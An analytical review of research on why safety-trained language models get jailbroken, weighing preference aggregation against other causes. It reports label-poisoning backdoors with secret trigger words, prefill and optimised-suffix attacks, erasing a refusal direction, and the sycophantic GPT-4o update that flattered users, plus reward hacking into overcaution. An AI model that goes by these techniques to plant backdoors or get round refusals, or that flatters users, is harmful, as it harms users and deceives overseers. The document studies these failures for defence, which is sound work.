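Developers often save money by having AI models write the responses in preference data, and may use several models to get more variety. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *More is Less* (April 2025) that this variety can make the trained policy much less safe.

The experiment used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six received the same initial training and were then each trained with DPO on several sets of 10,000 comparisons. The sets had the same prompts but differed in the source of the responses and in how the chosen response was selected.

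They then gave each policy 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the published attack success rates averaged over the six models.

| Responses compared | Basis for the label | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from an existing dataset, and the model's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
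| A larger model's, and the model's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's, and the model's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six small models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs from the existing dataset | Human annotators | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

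Using a better model's answers as the chosen responses was among the worst options. When the team repeated the comparison with prompts and data for general tasks, all the methods produced similar scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those tests wouldn't have noticed a problem.

Wang and colleagues blame a shortcut in the data. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, the model can reduce the training loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. In line with this, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When the model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier made more mistakes.

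The team couldn't identify the shortcut. One model had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they evened out the length of the responses, 60% after they stripped out stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance to the prompt.

The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. In the three worst datasets, the rejected response was always the model's own. The models had already received some safety training, so some of those responses were presumably refusals. DPO would then have lowered the probability of the model's own refusals, even where the chosen response was also a refusal. This would weaken safety whether or not the model picked up on anybody's style.

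Neither explanation involves preference aggregation. In the three worst datasets, the source of each response determined the label in advance, so nobody compared the two responses. In the pools, all the labels came from a single reward model. Human annotators labelled only the original pairs, and those pairs also contained different responses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having many annotators.

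Mixing sources doesn't seem harmful in itself, either. Four of the six policies had a lower attack success rate with the pool of 11 models than with the pool of six. The problem seems to be a shortcut that appears when the source of a response predicts its label.

Training on a model's own responses may not be safer than training on a varied pool, despite what the table suggests. The team also counted the answers that contained none of the usual refusal phrases. By this measure, policies trained on their own responses failed to refuse 54% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the pool of 11 models. Counting phrases is crude, since a refusal in unusual words counts as a failure, and the GPT-4o ratings are probably more reliable. The two methods rank in opposite order on the two measures, but the datasets labelled by source were the worst on both.

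The AdvBench requests also appear to have been undisguised. One example in the paper asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The rates therefore measure how often a policy failed to refuse a plain request, not how well it resisted jailbreaks.

### Deliberately false labels

Annotators can in theory gain by misreporting their preferences, but their false labels have to affect the trained model despite thousands of honest ones. Two studies from 2023 measured how many false labels this takes. Both used models that are now very old, so their exact figures matter less than what they show about how labels affect the trained policy.

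Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, reversed 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset. They wanted to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, while leaving its safety intact. They achieved the first aim, as the model wrote longer answers than a model trained on the original labels for 73% of test prompts. With 1% of labels reversed, the answers didn't get longer.

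The effect on safety was a side effect, and it is the more interesting result here.

| Reversed labels | Reward model ranks the safer answer first | Policy's answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5%, selected to limit the damage to safety | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| 5%, selected without that precaution | 69.9% | 13.7% |

In the last row, the share of harmful answers nearly doubled although the reward model was as accurate as before, so a developer who tested only the reward model would have missed the problem.

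In another experiment, the team reversed labels only on questions with a particular form. On all other questions, the reward model's accuracy again stayed at about 70%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3% with the careful selection and to 19.6% without it. The damage may have spread in a way that the accuracy test didn't detect, or reinforcement learning results may vary enough between runs that some of the increase is chance. The published figures don't include the repeated runs that would settle this.

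The team found that a more accurate reward model didn't necessarily produce a safer policy, and left the reason as an open question. This makes it hard to infer a policy's behaviour from a reward model's jailbreak rate. A policy trained on the mixed reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues could be safer or less safe than you would expect from that reward model's jailbreak rate.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious annotator who labels data so that adding a secret word to any request later gets the model to comply. They simulated this attack with the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

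False labels on 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, were enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. Its accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so the usual tests wouldn't have exposed the attack.

Corrupting the policy was much harder. The secret word did not reliably produce harmful answers until about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 comparisons, had false labels. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. With 3% false labels, the attack worked only if the team trained the policy for twice as long or limited the attack to one harmful topic.

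This tenfold gap shows that a reward model can rank harmful answers first for a certain kind of prompt without the policy learning to give them. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists false labels because it must already handle noisy ones, since honest annotators often disagree. If so, training that tolerates annotator disagreement would give some protection against this kind of jailbreak. They didn't vary the level of disagreement to test their hypothesis.

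How reinforcement learning works may explain the gap just as well, because the attacker can't write the policy's answers. The policy has to produce a harmful answer by itself before a high score can reinforce it, and a model with some safety training seldom does. More false labels mean more training prompts with the secret word, and so more chances for the policy to produce such an answer. Longer training also adds chances, which would explain why 3% was then enough.

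This experiment is the closest one here to a real jailbreak, because the policy refuses the plain request and answers the modified one. It also fits the false-labels claim better than it appears to from the raw percentages. The attacker supplied only a small share of all the labels but every label on prompts with the secret word, so those prompts had no honest labels to outweigh the false ones.

That was possible because in HH-RLHF the same annotator wrote each prompt and judged the responses to it. If three people had judged every comparison and the developer had kept the majority's choice, a lone attacker would have been outvoted every time. So the attack depended on too little aggregation within each comparison.

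Rando and Tramèr also tried adding the helpfulness labels to the training data, with 3% of labels false. The attack didn't become more effective, so at least in this test, pooling two criteria didn't make false labels more dangerous.

These findings are limited because somebody has to plant the secret word in the training data. Users found most known jailbreaks by trying prompts on a finished model, often one whose training data they could not change. Neither study tested whether careless errors could cause jailbreaks of that kind.

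### Honest labels that teach the wrong lesson

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, May 2026) showed that annotators can also teach a model something none of them wants without making any errors.

They began with a policy that they had deliberately made to usually mention "AI" in its good answers and leave it out of its poor ones. They had GPT-4.1 rank the policy's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, as an honest annotator would. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the resulting comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The figures were similar when people did the labelling, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

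When two answers differed in little except that one mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the answer that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time. It had learned the opposite of its annotator's preference because the labels recorded which answer won but not why.

Training raised the share of the policy's answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%, both with reinforcement learning and with DPO. The team also built policies with nine less innocent habits, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation. They didn't retrain these policies, but all nine habits became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

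When Hahm and colleagues mixed such comparisons into ordinary HH-RLHF data, the effect emerged once these comparisons made up just 5% of the total, and was then about as strong as with the original dataset. The 5% figure also appears in both of the 2023 studies, but this is probably a coincidence rather than a general threshold, because those studies found weaker or narrower effects at 3% and all three studies measured different things.

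The rise to nearly 100% overstates the effect of the labels alone. The policy's answers that mentioned AI were better, so even a fair judge would have favoured them. The team confirmed this by using four outside reward models, none biased toward mentioning AI, to choose the highest-scoring of several answers. Mentions of AI still became more common. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team used them to train two other policies that didn't have the habit of mentioning AI. Mentions rose modestly, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

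The habit was also hard to remove without losing the quality that came with it. Hahm and colleagues tried three existing types of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. With one, the habit still reached 100%, as it did with the standard type. The other two held it to 59% and 67%, but the policies improved much less, beating the original policy in 64% and 70% of comparisons instead of more than 90%.

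The cause here is closer to the shortcut in *More is Less*, where an irrelevant feature was also correlated with the chosen response. None of the three claims about aggregation describes this case. One grader supplied the labels, so people didn't disagree, and the labels were honest. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately wouldn't have helped either if the answers that mentioned AI were better by both criteria.

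A jailbreak could arise in the same way if the better-written answers to some kinds of prompt also tended to be more compliant. That seems plausible for borderline requests, where a full answer is more informative than a refusal. But Hahm and colleagues measured habits, not jailbreaks, and they leave open whether the pattern ever develops without someone building it in.

### The missing test

None of these five studies runs the most important test of the aggregation account, which is to change only the aggregation rule, train a policy on each version of the labels, and then measure the attack success rate. Ali and colleagues changed only the rule and trained a policy on each version, but they measured toxicity. Wang and colleagues, in *More is Less*, measured harmful compliance but changed the responses along with the labels. Rando and Tramèr tested a kind of jailbreak, but they varied the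 number of false labels and kept the rule the same.

A proper test would start with several honest labels on each comparison, including many comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer. Researchers would combine the same labels by different rules, such as majority vote, pooling every label, or scoring each criterion separately. Each rule would get the same number of training comparisons, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a result like the one for full consensus. Each rule would also need several training runs, given how much the harmful-answer rates in the rank-poisoning study changed while the reward model's accuracy stayed the same.

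The researchers would then have to test the policies on two versions of each harmful request, one plainly worded and one disguised, because if the aggregation account is right, a bad rule will increase compliance more on the disguised version. They should also count refusals of innocent requests.

Researchers would need about 290 independent prompts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 30% to 20%. The 100 requests that *More is Less* used would be too few.

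An easier first test of the pooled-objectives claim would be to train one policy on the standard score from Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment and another on their best DPL score, then attack both. Both scores come from the same labels, so if the DPL policy were harder to jailbreak without refusing more harmless requests, the most likely reason would be the way the labels were combined.

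## What finished and deployed models show about the cause

Nobody has run that test, so researchers have to rely on finished models. They can compare models that differ in one part of their training and look inside a model while a jailbreak is working. Results from both approaches support explanations of jailbreaks that don't involve preference aggregation, though they don't rule it out.

### The same labels, different weaknesses

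If the preference labels determined which jailbreaks work, models trained on the same labels should have the same weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models in a way that makes it possible to check this.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 had pretrained (given the first round of training to) a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by DPO on preference comparisons.

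Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge recorded how often it failed to refuse. This is a looser measure than the attack success rate, because an answer can avoid refusing without being harmful. The table shows how closely each pair of models' non-refusal rates on the same prompts correlated, after correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 answers. The last column shows what share of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time the other also failed to refuse that often.

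| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the models' weaknesses almost as much as switching to different data. Even when the team repeated one run twice from its original seed, models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in how graphics processors calculate build up over a long run. So which jailbreaks work on a given model depends partly on chance.

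Results from attacks on a single model may not hold for a model from another training run on the same data. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on the other only 27% of the time.

All 150 models learned from the same preference comparisons, which Ai2 had combined in the same way. If a jailbreak works on one model but fails on another, conflicts in the labels and the way they were combined can't be the whole reason.

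But the study doesn't refute the aggregation account, because neither the preference data nor the way of combining it varied. If pooling made all 150 models more willing to comply, these correlations wouldn't show it, since a factor that is the same for every model can't explain differences between them. Even models that shared neither a run nor a dataset correlated at 0.779. Their common preference data might be part of the reason, and another part is surely that some prompts are stronger jailbreaks than others.

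Pooled labels could also cause different models to fail on different prompts. How a policy extends a label to new prompts presumably depends on what it learned in pretraining, so two models could learn the same bad compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness but apply it to different prompts.

### What changes how often a model breaks

The choice of pretraining data had little effect on which prompts broke a model but seems to have had more effect on how often the model broke. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety-training examples. These shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with a different automatic judge, the dataset accounted for 23% and the run for 49%.

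The team also replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, which made up about 13% of the examples in that stage. The replacements came from five other public sources and included the same number of refusals of harmful requests. The team left the DPO stage unchanged. The average non-refusal rate fell from 0.49 to 0.25 on the main dataset, and it also fell on the two other datasets they tried.

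Part of this drop may come from the judge. When the team checked the judge's labels by hand, people agreed with only 53% of the non-refusals it had recorded for the original models, but with 76% of those for the models with the new safety data. Multiplying each rate by the matching share gives about 0.26 and 0.19, a much smaller improvement. However, the 53% is an average over all 25 datasets. On the main dataset alone the share was 75%, which would put the original rate at about 0.37, but that share is based on just ten answers. The new safety data probably made the models harder to jailbreak, but it's hard to say by how much.

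Replacing the safety data had a clearer effect on which prompts worked. The correlation was only 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data, compared with 0.811 between models from different runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues therefore limit their claim about the importance of the pretraining run to models with the same safety training.

Most of the change came from one group of test prompts. The original safety data included examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied 2,000 of the test prompts. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on 1,212 jailbreaks from another source. This looks like mismatched generalisation, since what a model refuses depends on the kinds of prompts its safety examples cover. Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain why the models became less vulnerable overall after losing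 the WildJailbreak examples, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

None of this involved preference comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on one answer to each prompt, so there are no preferences to aggregate. A mixture of five safety datasets does combine the views of five groups of developers on what to refuse, but the study wasn't designed to test whether this kind of pooling matters.

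### Jailbreaks without pooled human preferences

Models that have had no preference training can also be useful evidence. If pooled preferences were necessary for jailbreaks, such models should resist them.

Ai2 has published its one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at three stages of training. Chang and colleagues tested each version as a reference point, separately from their main comparison. Many of the harmless prompts in the table sound alarming.

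| Stage of training | Jailbreak prompts not refused | Plain harmful requests not refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 14.7% | 55.7% |
| After DPO | 38.7% | 22.8% | 69.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 22.8% | 70.0% |

Jailbreaks worked about a quarter of the time, by the judge's count, before the model was trained on any preference comparisons. The judge overcounts successes, but probably not by so much that the true rate is close to zero.

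DPO then raised the model's non-refusal rate by about 14 percentage points on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The pooled-objectives claim predicts this increase if most comparisons reward helpfulness. But training on helpfulness comparisons alone, with no other objective to pool, could have had the same effect, and there is only one model at each stage.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) classifies 13 chat models by type of safety training, listing the Llama 2 models as trained with preference optimisation and the Qwen models with fine-tuning alone. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time against Llama 2 models and between 28% and 42% of the time against Qwen models. Attacks that add a string of odd text, found by computer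 search for each request, succeeded 28% to 36% of the time against Llama 2 models and about 80% of the time against the two Qwen models tested.

The models without preference training were much easier to jailbreak, which suggests that a model can be vulnerable without pooled preferences. This doesn't prove that preference training protects a model, because the two families come from different companies and Llama 2 had built-in safety instructions during the tests.

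Models that learn what is harmful from written rules and AI graders offer another comparison. An early example is Claude v1.3, which Anthropic trained partly with Constitutional AI, so human annotators' disagreements about harm had much less influence on its training. Wei and colleagues jailbroke it and two other models in 2023, and jailbreaks have continued to work on later models trained with rules and AI graders.

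This counts against the pooled-people claim as a general explanation of jailbreaks. It is much weaker evidence about pooled objectives. Replacing human judges of harmlessness with rules or an AI grader removes one source of disagreement, but developers still have to combine harmlessness with helpfulness and decide how much each criterion counts. The written principles can also conflict with one another.

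### Refusals that are only a few words deep

If safety training can be fragile without pooled preferences, something else must be able to cause the fragility. One possible cause is that the training mostly changes how an answer begins. The best-known version of this explanation is in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

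The team noticed that refusals nearly always open the same way. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the team made the base version, which had no safety training, start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. For Google's Gemma, the same opening lowered the rate from 85% to 1%. A model could therefore pass an ordinary safety test just by learning to open with an apology.

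To check whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' token-by-token predictions on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

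They attribute the weakness to which answers appear in training. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes itself. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for how it would continue one. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't fill the gap either, because people writing example answers don't naturally write half a bomb recipe and then refuse. A perfectly consistent annotator with a single criterion would leave the same weakness, which makes this explanation a real alternative to the aggregation account.

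Qi and colleagues also tested whether making refusals deeper helps. They wrote 256 training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and mixed these with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this extra training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
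| Supply the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Add an optimised string of odd text to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Vary the sampling settings until an answer gets through | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model remained about as useful as before, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a standard reference model, down from 51.8%. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so some of the improvement could come from extra conventional safety training. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that a large part of this model's vulnerability could be fixed without relabeling or recombining any preferences.

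The explanation works best for attacks that control the beginning of the answer. It's less complete for disguised requests, because it doesn't account for why the disguise makes the model open with an answer instead of an apology. Aggregation could play a part. If a pooled reward model scores refusals only slightly above compliance on some kinds of prompts, the policy's tendency to open with a refusal will be weaker on those prompts, and because training is shallow, the model won't correct the mistake later in the answer.

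The Llama 2 results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow safety training as an established fact about current models. Its method trains a model to assess the conversation and write a decision before it answers. This spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few words.

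*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then read the model's internal state at that point. The state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further the answer had gone. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer despite a strong internal signal that it is harmful. In such cases, the problem is mainly that the model fails to act on that signal.

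### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

To find where a model's refusals come from, Arditi and colleagues ran each of their 13 models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its internal activity. They subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, $\hat{r}$, in the space of possible activity. They could then erase that direction from the activity $x$ wherever it appeared:

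$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

After this change, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

They found a refusal direction in models with and without preference training, so it isn't a by-product of pooled preferences. In one jailbreak, adding an optimised string of odd text to harmful requests reduced activity along this direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. Attention in the parts of the network that normally process the harmful instruction shifted to the added text. But they tested this jailbreak with only one string on one small model.

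Later work complicates this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals for lack of ability. Pushing a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

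Evidence from the 150-model study fits this separation. For 21 of the 25 datasets, models from different pretraining runs agreed almost perfectly on how strongly each prompt activated a direction for harm. Their refusals of those prompts agreed much less. So the models largely represented the same prompts as harmful, but differed in whether that representation led to refusal.

Chang and colleagues then changed the refusal signal directly. For each prompt, they measured one model's activity along its refusal direction and gave a model from another run the same value. Two models from different runs are less alike than two from the same run, and matching this one number per prompt closed about half of that gap. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike.

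The findings on refusal directions help explain how a model refuses, but not why its training left the refusal easy to switch off, so they don't compete with the aggregation account. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a jailbroken model sometimes still recognises the request as dangerous, which makes it less likely that those jailbreaks work by hiding the harm from the model. It is still unclear why the model then complies. It might have learned a bad compromise from pooled labels, or refusals that are too shallow to survive an unusual opening.

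### Jailbreaks as errors in an implicit reward

An explanation from 2024 sounds closer to the aggregation account. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, argue that jailbreaks succeed where training has rewarded the wrong answer. Outsiders can't usually see the reward model behind a commercial chatbot, so the team infers a reward as DPO does, by comparing the finished policy $\pi$ with the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their measure, ReGap, is the difference between the implicit rewards for a safe answer $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$:

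$$\mathrm{ReGap} = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

For example, suppose the finished model is three times as likely as the starting model to give the safe answer to a plain request, and a tenth as likely to give the harmful one. ReGap is then $\ln 3 + \ln 10$, or about 3.4. If, on a disguised version, the finished model is just as likely as the starting model to give the safe answer but twice as likely to give the harmful one, ReGap is $-\ln 2$, or about −0.7. A negative value means training made the harmful answer more likely relative to the safe one on that prompt.

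The team tested ReGap on five models with planted triggers like those in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. ReGap was negative for about 20% of harmful prompts without a trigger, about 40% of those with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% of those with the model's own trigger.

The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks because the team used what the model wrote with the trigger as the harmful answer and what it wrote without the trigger as the safe one. With the trigger present, the model was almost certain to assign the harmful answer a higher probability. The test shows that ReGap can detect a jailbreak that is known to work, but it provides little evidence about what caused the jailbreak. The 20% without a trigger also indicates that a negative value doesn't mean the model will give a harmful answer. The starting model may have been so unlikely to give that answer that it remains rare even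 after a large increase.

Every trained model has an implicit reward in this sense, even if no human ever compared two answers, so one can describe any safety training failure as an error in that reward. Xie and colleagues name noisy preference data and poor generalisation to new prompts as sources of such errors. Aggregation could contribute to the first, while the second is mismatched generalisation. Their account is therefore best seen as a way to locate failures that could have either cause. It could be useful for this because researchers could train policies on the same labels combined in different ways and check whether ReGap changes more on disguised requests than on plain ones.

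### GPT-4o's flattery problem

The best public example of combined signals going wrong in a deployed model is an OpenAI update from April 2025, though it wasn't a jailbreak. Users found that the update had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

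OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

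A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If feedback has half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer scores 0.25 higher overall. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher. Hard optimisation turns this small change into a large one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy goes from favouring the honest answer by about 12 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by about 150 to 1. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

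OpenAI's tests mostly missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User ratings were a poor safeguard because they had the same bias as the new reward signal.

This gives the aggregation account decent evidence that the mix of signals affects how a deployed model behaves, and that a bad mix can get past a large company's checks. It fits the pooled-objectives claim best, because a signal for what users like worked against signals for other qualities. It gives less support to the pooled-people claim. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" of 500 million weekly users, but it attributed the problem to giving short-term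 feedback too much weight, not to disagreement between users.

The evidence is limited even for pooled objectives. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the model that differed only in lacking the feedback signal.

GPT-4o flattered people who had sent ordinary messages, so no attacker was involved. A signal based on user ratings could plausibly weaken refusals too, since the people who played chatbot users in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full answers over refusals, whatever their motives. But OpenAI didn't report any change in how often GPT-4o refused harmful requests. The safety tests that could have blocked the release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the update presumably passed them.

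## Defences that change how feedback is combined

If the way developers combine feedback weakens refusals, combining it differently should strengthen them. Developers can keep feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness separate for longer, let safety override helpfulness in the labels, change the formula that combines the two scores, or discount scores that look unreliable. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but mostly on openly harmful requests, so a good safety result doesn't necessarily mean a method stops jailbreaks.

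### Keeping the criteria apart

A developer can record who gave each label and by which criterion, and give that record, $z$, to the reward model as an extra input. The loss on each comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)$$

The reward model can then output a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score for the same answer, instead of one compromise between them.

Developers can easily record which criterion each judgment was based on when annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, as they did for HH-RLHF. Recording who made the judgment is probably less useful, since demographic traits explained little of the disagreement between annotators in DIVE and PluriHarms.

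Separate scores still need a rule for combining them. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes helpfulness the goal and harm a limit. One model gives each answer a reward $r$ for helpfulness, another gives it a cost $c$ for harm, and the policy has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

In practice, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ while adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on harm. This weight rises while the average harm score $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is above the limit $d$ and falls when it is below. With fixed weights, a large enough gain in helpfulness can always offset the same amount of harm.

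The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Suppose the limit is 0, a refusal has a cost of −1 and a harmful answer has a cost of 5. A policy that refuses 99% of harmful requests and complies with the 1% that are cleverly disguised has an average cost of −0.94, well within the limit.

Another option is to build the priority into the labels. Under safety-first labelling, the more helpful answer wins if both are safe. Otherwise, the more harmless one wins.

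This rule would prevent the Borda failures described earlier, provided that annotators agree on which answers are safe. Under the rule, an unsafe answer can beat only other unsafe answers, and a safe answer beats all of those too. The safe answer also wins the direct comparison, so its Borda count is always higher, even if clumsy harmful answers are added to the set. But annotators often disagree about whether borderline answers are safe, and then the pooled labels for those answers conflict again. The rule also doesn't help if the reward model fails to extend the ranking to a disguised prompt.

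Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared both approaches with a method of their own. They train four models with DPO, one to be helpful, one to be harmless, and one on the reversed labels for each criterion. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector, $\phi_H$, and the same subtraction for harmlessness gives $\phi_S$. They then add both to the weights of the starting model:

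$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_H\,\phi_H + \eta_S\,\phi_S$$

A developer can change $\eta_H$ and $\eta_S$ in seconds, without retraining, but anyone else who has the vectors can reduce the model's harmlessness just as easily.

The comparison used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the trained models' answers, averaged over the three models. Higher is better in both columns.

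| How the criteria are combined | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per criterion, then merged weights (Reward Soup) | Reinforcement learning | 5.42 | 8.65 |
| Harm as a limit (Safe RLHF) | Reinforcement learning | 4.90 | 8.13 |
| Preference vectors | DPO | 5.57 | 7.77 |
| Safety-first labels | DPO | 5.28 | 6.40 |
| One ranking over both criteria (BFPO) | DPO | 5.13 | 5.83 |

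Safety-first labels did worse on harmlessness than their design would suggest. The training method may be part of the reason, since both reinforcement learning methods scored above 8 and all the DPO methods scored below 8. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on the two sets of labels mixed together, so it can't show how much any of these rules improves on simple pooling.

Safe RLHF's average obscures a poor result on one model, Mistral-7B, where it scored 3.40 for helpfulness while the other methods scored between 4.73 and 4.97. Liang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its harmlessness score by becoming too cautious.

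### Multiplying instead of adding

When helpfulness and safety are scored separately, the formula that combines the scores can decide whether a jailbroken answer wins. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the sum weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
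| Safe partial answer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The jailbroken answer scores higher than the safe partial answer under the sum and lower under the product. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy would favour the jailbroken answer by about 2 to 1 under the sum and the safe one by about 22 to 1 under the product.

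Different weights would also fix this example, since the safe partial answer scores higher whenever the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.64. But a weighted sum limits how much safety can matter. With the example's weights, a low safety score lowers an answer's total by at most 0.3, so the jailbroken answer would still win, by 0.63 to 0.58, even if its safety score were zero.

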